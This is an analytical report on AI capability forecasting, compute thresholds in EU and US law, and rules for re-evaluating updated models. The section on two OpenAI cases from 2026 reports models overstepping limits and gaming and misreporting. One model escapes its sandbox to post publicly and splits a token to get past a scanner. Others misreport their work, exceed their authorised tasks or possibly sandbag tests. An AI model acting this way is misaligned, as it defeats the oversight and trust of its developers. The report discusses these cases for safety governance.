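A small fine-tune adds very little compute, but it can greatly increase the amount of text on one subject in a model's training data. If one in a million of a base model's 10 trillion training tokens concerns work with pathogens, that is 10 million tokens, and a fine-tune on a billion tokens of specialised biology would add a hundred times as many. Whether this makes the model dangerous depends on what the text contains and how much the base model can learn from it, and the FLOP count measures neither. The same applies to a small fine-tune on cyberattacks.

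Reinforcement learning can produce large gains without further pre-training. In an early example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to raise its base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0% (*DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025).

Distillation then gave much of this ability to smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the same competition, while large-scale reinforcement learning on the same small model had reached only 47.0%. The small model's own training compute poorly predicted its ability because much of the relevant computing had gone into R1. These are mathematics scores, and the gain in a dangerous capability could be larger or smaller.

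A model can also achieve more without further training. In the Delphi tests, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored near zero without help. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. On these problems, this help raised scores about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Few users will have half the solution to a hard problem, but search tools, technical documents and an expert's advice can each supply part of one. A larger token budget also helps, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its cyber tests.

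The combined effect can be large even between two releases a few weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model that costs developers a quarter as much per token, managed 50.5%. Reinforcement learning, new data or better use of tools could each have contributed to the gain. Part of the gain might not reflect greater skill, because the flaws became public between June and August and more recent training data could have included descriptions of them.

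Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models. By his account, cyber tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. The testers may also have measured different skills. If specialists with access to the finished model disagree about whether its abilities grew, a forecast made before training deserves even less confidence.

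OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, its measure of how much a model can help improve AI systems. An update with a minor version number had therefore crossed a threshold that none of OpenAI's earlier released models had reached. GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold, although it did nearly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on the browser test. A developer that used one capability to predict the other would have misjudged one of the two models.

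### Two OpenAI cases from 2026

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do. Misaligned behaviour is something it does against the wishes of its user or developer. A highly capable model may follow its instructions and a much weaker one may ignore them, so forecasting a model's capabilities does little to predict its behaviour. The two cases below mainly concern behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

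One failure came during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model competing to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

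In another task, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole task rather than judging each action separately. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is OpenAI's own account, and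 it gives no failure rates before or after the changes.

Escaping a sandbox also takes some skill at finding vulnerabilities, but OpenAI attributes the difference from earlier models largely to persistence. A test that stops after ten minutes cannot show what a model will do after an hour of failed attempts. A developer therefore can't safely presume that an update is safe because it passed the same tests as its predecessors if the update can work for much longer than those tests last. The case is weaker evidence about routine runs, because OpenAI had set out to build a new kind of model and was already limiting its use.

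GPT-6.1 Astra looked much more like an ordinary update. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

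The same model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it is difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Training the model not to give up may therefore have caused some of the overreach, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause when it cancelled the release.

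Even the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was an uncertain baseline. OpenAI had rated it better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in cyber simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced the results.

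The GPT-6.1 case shows that a model can behave worse than its predecessor while its useful performance improves. If OpenAI had skipped the alignment tests because GPT-6 Astra had done well on them, it would have missed the regression. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned honesty and authorisation, so the case is not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a new dangerous capability.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the base model for future versions of GPT-6 and planned further reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

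### Ranking runs and exempting them

A forecast can be good enough to decide which runs to test first but too weak to justify leaving the others untested. Suppose a forecast ranks the 200 routine runs in the worked example, and the top 20 account for 60% of the expected dangerous runs. Each of those 20 has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, six times the average and roughly enough to justify a full evaluation. Each of the other 180 has only a 0.04% chance, but together they account for 0.08 expected dangerous runs, nearly as many as the flagship's 0.10.

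Several signals are good enough for ranking runs. Compute is a reasonable one for pre-training runs that use similar methods, and its use in law is easiest to defend there. For later runs, better signals are the strength of the base model, any use of outputs from a stronger model, training data on biology or hacking, and reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. The evidence supports ranking a run higher for each of these, but not assigning any of them a precise weight.

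Giving models hints on quick tests could improve the ranking. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one attempt per problem, with part of the solution shown, ranked nearly indistinguishable models as accurately as five attempts without the hint. Compared with one attempt without a hint, one attempt with a hint correctly ordered roughly 16 more of every 100 pairs of models on AIME and 13 more on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints could use such a test to decide which to examine first, if it had suitable worked solutions.

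Forecasts are not accurate enough to justify exempting runs from safety evaluations. A median error of 4.3 percentage points means that half the forecasts were off by more than that, and even an error of that size can matter when a user can try repeatedly. Suppose a model is forecast to have a 2% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, but the true chance is 6.3%. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 73%, compared with 33% under the forecast.

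Exempting a model from a full evaluation requires stronger evidence, usually from a test of the model itself. A model that fails a task even after being fine-tuned on it and given good tools, a large token budget and much of the solution is probably far from succeeding unaided. This result supports an exemption for that model and that capability, unless the model was deliberately underperforming. The exemption covers later models in the lineage only while their changes are too small to make success likely, and the re-testing rules have to define how small that is. A small run that starts from scratch and learns nothing from a stronger model is also a good candidate for exemption, because its compute limits what it can learn, though a specialised biology model could be an exception.

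None of this evidence about capability justifies exempting a model from behavioural tests. The developer of GPT-6.1 Astra knew the previous model well but still discovered Astra's problems only when it tested the new model.

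## Compute thresholds in law

Laws use training compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny before any have been tested. Models above a threshold are subject to stricter duties, and the rest are largely exempt.

### Sorting models before they exist

A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before pre-training starts, so it can calculate the compute in advance. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens falls below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold, regardless of what the extra text contained.

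A run's training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 5,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten and a half weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A company that rents out the chips can make the same calculation without seeing the model or its training data.

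### The EU's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties than developers of other general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure is still in *Article 51* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, when amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After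 The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Under *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition, "cumulative" computation includes pre-training and all other computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Developers often know early that they will meet it because they allocate computing power well in advance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that the duty can arise before training is complete. The notification must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to estimate it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission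 can therefore learn about a powerful model early enough to ask how its developer plans to test it.

The developer of a model that crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. This power matters for small models with unusual training, but someone first has to notice that such a model is dangerous. The Act does not require developers of models outside the class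 to run the evaluations that would reveal the danger.

### State laws in the United States

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order lowered the threshold to 10²³, which could cover small, specialised biology models that the general threshold would miss. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

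California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even before the run has used that much compute. All frontier developers have some duties, but the heaviest, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

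New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute. The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois SB 315 also regulates frontier model developers.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so the 10²⁶ threshold determines whether a model is a frontier model, regardless of how dangerous it is. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act.

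Many models fall between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Of those 25, 23 were between the two thresholds. The other two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were estimated to be above 10²⁶, though the figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

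### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk but defend its use because better measures are hard to obtain early. Evaluators cannot measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and nobody can count its users before release. Compute is easy to calculate and loosely tracks capability, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. A regulator can therefore use it to decide which developers must notify the government and evaluate their models. Heim and Koessler would then use the evaluation results, rather than compute, to determine which safeguards a model needs.

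Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, adding that training at this scale costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a threshold does not affect universities, small companies and individual researchers. Epoch AI's figures support this. Of the more than 3,700 models from all periods in its database, only 33 were above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than 1%.

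A compute threshold serves as a screening test that uses almost no evaluation time. False positives are tolerable if they lead only to a notification and an evaluation that the developer would have done anyway. The threshold's value also depends on how many dangerous models it misses.

### Objections to the proxy

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that compute is a poor guide to capability because better data, new architectures and improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance with little extra compute. She adds that a model's risk is hard to judge from its capability, since risk also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024)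 turned her argument into advice for policymakers.

As evidence, Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, beats Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. However, the laws set thresholds by training compute, and Falcon used only about five times as much as Llama because its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. Falcon was also several months older. The comparison is good evidence that algorithms and data improve quickly and that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but it does not show that compute is uninformative about models trained at the same time with similar methods.

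Cohere also claimed that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in use. In July 2024 that was probably true of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but it was wrong for the EU's 10²⁵ threshold if Epoch AI's estimates are right. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

A more serious objection is that compute thresholds can miss improvements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it makes little difference to the total and developers do it too often to keep measuring it. The EU and California count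 it, but adding 1% to the total does not reflect an improvement worth a fivefold increase in compute. Heim and Koessler's figures predate the large reinforcement-learning runs that followed DeepSeek-R1, so the case for leaving this compute out has weakened.

Distillation creates a similar gap. A teacher model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate 800,000 training examples of 5,000 tokens each, at two operations per parameter per token. The EU's recital counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but does not clearly count the far larger compute used to train the teacher. New York's original bill addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

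Cohere also warned that developers might game a threshold instead of reducing risk. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. Their reply is convincing for a developer that would have to cut its compute tenfold, but much less so for one just above the threshold. If the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.05, using 10% less compute to stay under the threshold raises the removable part of a model's loss by only 0.5%.

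Heim and Koessler also say that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is only to select models for a closer look. This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless, but it does little to answer the complaint about dangerous small models, because a model below the threshold may never get that closer look. They expect other laws to cover part of that risk. The EU's power of designation covers another part, if the Commission learns about the model in time.

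### How fast a fixed line erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Two years later the same capability needs

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer could then train a model with that capability using compute equal to about a ninth of California's threshold. That amount would still be just above the EU's threshold, but the compute needed would fall below it within a few more weeks.

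Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. A 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

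| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to match a model at the threshold falls tenfold in under four years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figures leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning. For a capability such as hacking, which depends on all three, the compute needed could fall faster.

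Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a compute threshold, so legislators should not necessarily lower it every year. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, or society may become better at withstanding attacks. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more companies with fewer resources. A threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while dangerous ones appear below it.

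The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each compute threshold. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4 and 6.3 with three times as much weight on the lower rate. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about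 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

A forecast published in April 2025 gives a median estimate of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306), and 81 trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval: 45 to 148). At the time of publication, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one.

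Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published the following month, instead projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many models will be close to it. It counts only notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive or historically important. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those dates would give nearly 120 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but inside their interval. Epoch AI's own scenarios differ more than the two forecasts do, ranging from 61 models in 2030 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms and spreads to more developers.

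Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP is close to Kumar and Manning's starting figure, but it barely tests their forecast because it came only a few months later and draws on the same database. Both forecasts also leave out most fine-tuned versions, so neither predicts how many models a regulator would have to supervise if modified versions counted separately. Kumar and Manning add that their figures could be too high for the EU, because some of the models will never be sold there.

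The count is uncertain because developers often do not publish their compute. Epoch AI had to infer many of the figures for the 33 models from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven estimates it lists put a model above 10²⁵ when its true compute was below that. Another 22 models may have exceeded 10²⁵. GPT-4.5's estimated compute of 6.4 × 10²⁵ is below California's threshold, but an error of average size could mean the true figure is above it.

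A regulator depends largely on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A law can keep the number of covered models manageable by setting its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examine a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year. If a full evaluation takes one team four weeks, evaluating 15 models would take 60 team-weeks.

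The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a relative threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate reach that threshold. GPT-4o falls below it, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This relative threshold is useful for finding new capabilities, because the models most likely to show something unfamiliar are those near the frontier, but it is poorly suited to known dangers. Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the 4- to 5-fold range that Kumar and Manning cite. After about 18 months the threshold will have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer could repeat today's largest run without being covered. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same compute would also produce a better model, equivalent to one trained today with more than five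 times as much. That model would be no safer for being trained 18 months later, unless defences had improved in the meantime.

A relative threshold also makes it harder for developers to plan, because a competitor's unannounced run can move it. A recital of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the presumption developers must apply uses a fixed compute threshold. A regulator could combine the two, using a fixed threshold for notification and a relative one to decide how to allocate its own evaluation time.

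### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating how AI companies work instead of attaching duties to particular models. They would choose which companies to regulate using a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development.

Rules for a whole company work better for many training runs than a model threshold does, because they can cover experiments, internal deployments and routine runs, not just the final runs behind released models. They also still apply when a company moves its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

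A rule that covers developers according to how much they spend may miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from a larger one. The rule also does not specify which of a developer's runs need a full evaluation. The developer still has to decide how to divide its safety budget among them, although a regulator can now ask how it did so.

California and New York combine the two approaches by applying the heaviest duties only to companies that train a large model and have high revenue. The revenue test leaves a gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no product yet could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still escape those duties.

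Anthropic (2026) proposed a scope rule that closes this gap in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. The rule would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would take longer to become outdated. It can be lower without covering many more small companies because the revenue and spending tests exclude most of them.

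Anthropic describes the aim as covering models with dangerous capabilities, but the rule contains no capability test. Anthropic says only that one may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, and proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. A capability test would in principle cover small dangerous models, but applying it would require evaluating models that are not yet covered, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid. Until such a test is added, a dangerous model from a company below both money tests would remain outside the proposal, however much compute the company used.

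### Permitted, monitored and banned training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction.

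In the ban Scher and colleagues propose, the threshold itself determines what is allowed, a use that Heim and Koessler generally advise against. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They conclude that the threshold should be low, at the risk of sacrificing useful AI, because setting it too high could be catastrophic. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could continue to use existing models.

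To enforce its thresholds, the agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Running at full speed, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size would be a slow way to break the ban, but it would pass 10²² in about a week. The chip limit would therefore help enforce the upper threshold much more than the lower one, for which inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as intelligence and whistleblowers.

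Better algorithms would also make these thresholds less effective. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also restricting research into better training methods and allowing the parties to change the thresholds. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

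## When an updated model must be evaluated again

Most training runs start from an existing model and produce a version that the last evaluation did not cover. Evaluating every version in depth would exhaust the safety budget, but developers can't safely presume that updates are harmless either, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Laws and company policies therefore require a new evaluation after a set trigger, such as an amount of added compute or a number of months.

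### Later training under EU law

Duties under the EU's AI Act apply to each model, so a developer needs to know whether an update counts as a new one. The European Commission interprets the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Orrick's summary, anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. This includes fine-tuning for a special purpose and work that others do on the developer's behalf. The developer's duties begin with the pre-training run and continue through any changes after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

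This stops a developer from dividing one large model into several small ones on paper. Suppose pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning before release adds 2 × 10²⁴. Counted as separate models, each would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but counted as one model they total 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

But if no update is ever a new model, releasing one does not automatically require the assessment that a new model needs. A developer could keep improving what is legally the same model for years, so something other than the definition of a model has to determine when its evaluation has expired. In the EU, that is mainly the Code of Practice.

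The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and plans to revise them as technology and markets change.

### Modifications by other companies

A company that modifies someone else's model can become its "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the company would have to train it on another 3.3 trillion tokens. A fine-tune on a billion tokens uses about 1/3,300 of that.

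The company may not know how much compute the original developer used. For that case, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's guide, gives a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Most models with systemic risk have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the substitute will usually be stricter than a threshold based on the actual compute.

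Once a modification passes the threshold, the new provider's documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those duties also include evaluating the model.

The threshold of one third of the original training compute is far too high to catch every modification that matters. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter distilled model by fine-tuning a base model from another company, Alibaba. One pass of fine-tuning on 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Alibaba used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the base model on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek therefore greatly changed the model's mathematical ability with less than a thousandth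 of the original compute.

Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If each counts only the compute it adds, four companies that each add 30% of the original compute would more than double the total, and none of them would become the provider.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. This law-firm commentary treats the one-third figure as a presumption and advises companies to consider case by case whether they have changed a model significantly. The FAQ is less demanding because it treats the figure as the condition itself.

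A developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot evaluate the versions others make from them and can only anticipate their changes before the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, suggests fine-tuning a model during its evaluation if OpenAI plans to release the parameters.

### Lighter tests and full assessments in the EU Code

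OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the EU AI Act.

The chapter calls for two levels of evaluation. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the compute available for answering, or the tools the model can use. If a lighter test reveals a problem, the developer must investigate more broadly or deeply. The lighter tests work like the screening tests in the worked example, except that the developer must commit to a schedule in advance.

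A developer must complete the full assessment before a model first goes on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. This could happen because further training, new tools or more inference compute changed the model's capabilities, because a serious incident occurred, or because a better evaluation method cast doubt on the old results. If the cause is the developer's own change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. This is the strongest re-testing rule in the laws discussed here, although it depends on the developer recognising that the change is material.

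The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The report sets out a model's risks and safeguards. A developer can skip the update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

It can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be one that has passed the full assessment or was already on the market before the Code appeared. The developer has to show that:

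- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk
- no known difference in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need an independent outside evaluation for that risk.

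This provision could save a lot of effort on routine updates, but it relies heavily on the benchmarks. If both models score 98%, the test is too easy to show which is more dangerous. A short test can also hide gradual progress. Suppose a model's true score on a 100-question test starts at 50% and rises by three percentage points with each update. Random error in the difference between two models' scores is about seven points, so no single update would produce a clear difference. After five updates, however, the model would be 15 points above the original, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The Code's use of a fixed reference model is therefore valuable, as long as developers do not keep replacing it with newer models that they have assessed leniently.

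### Substantial modification in California

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the report, a large frontier developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these summaries when it releases the model, whereas the EU Code requires developers to finish the assessment before release.

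SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, but the law does not define "substantial" itself. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to publish a new report.

SB 53 has a separate rule for internal use, which is the only use many checkpoints and experimental versions get. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they tell the office about, but the rule does not require a new assessment each time. The framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages these risks, though the developer decides how deeply and how often to test.

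Both the EU Code and SB 53 therefore rely on triggers that developers write for themselves.

### The early numerical triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all initially used numerical triggers for re-evaluation based on effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Two of them also set a time limit.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
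| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x, including partway through a run | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of fine-tuning and other improvements |

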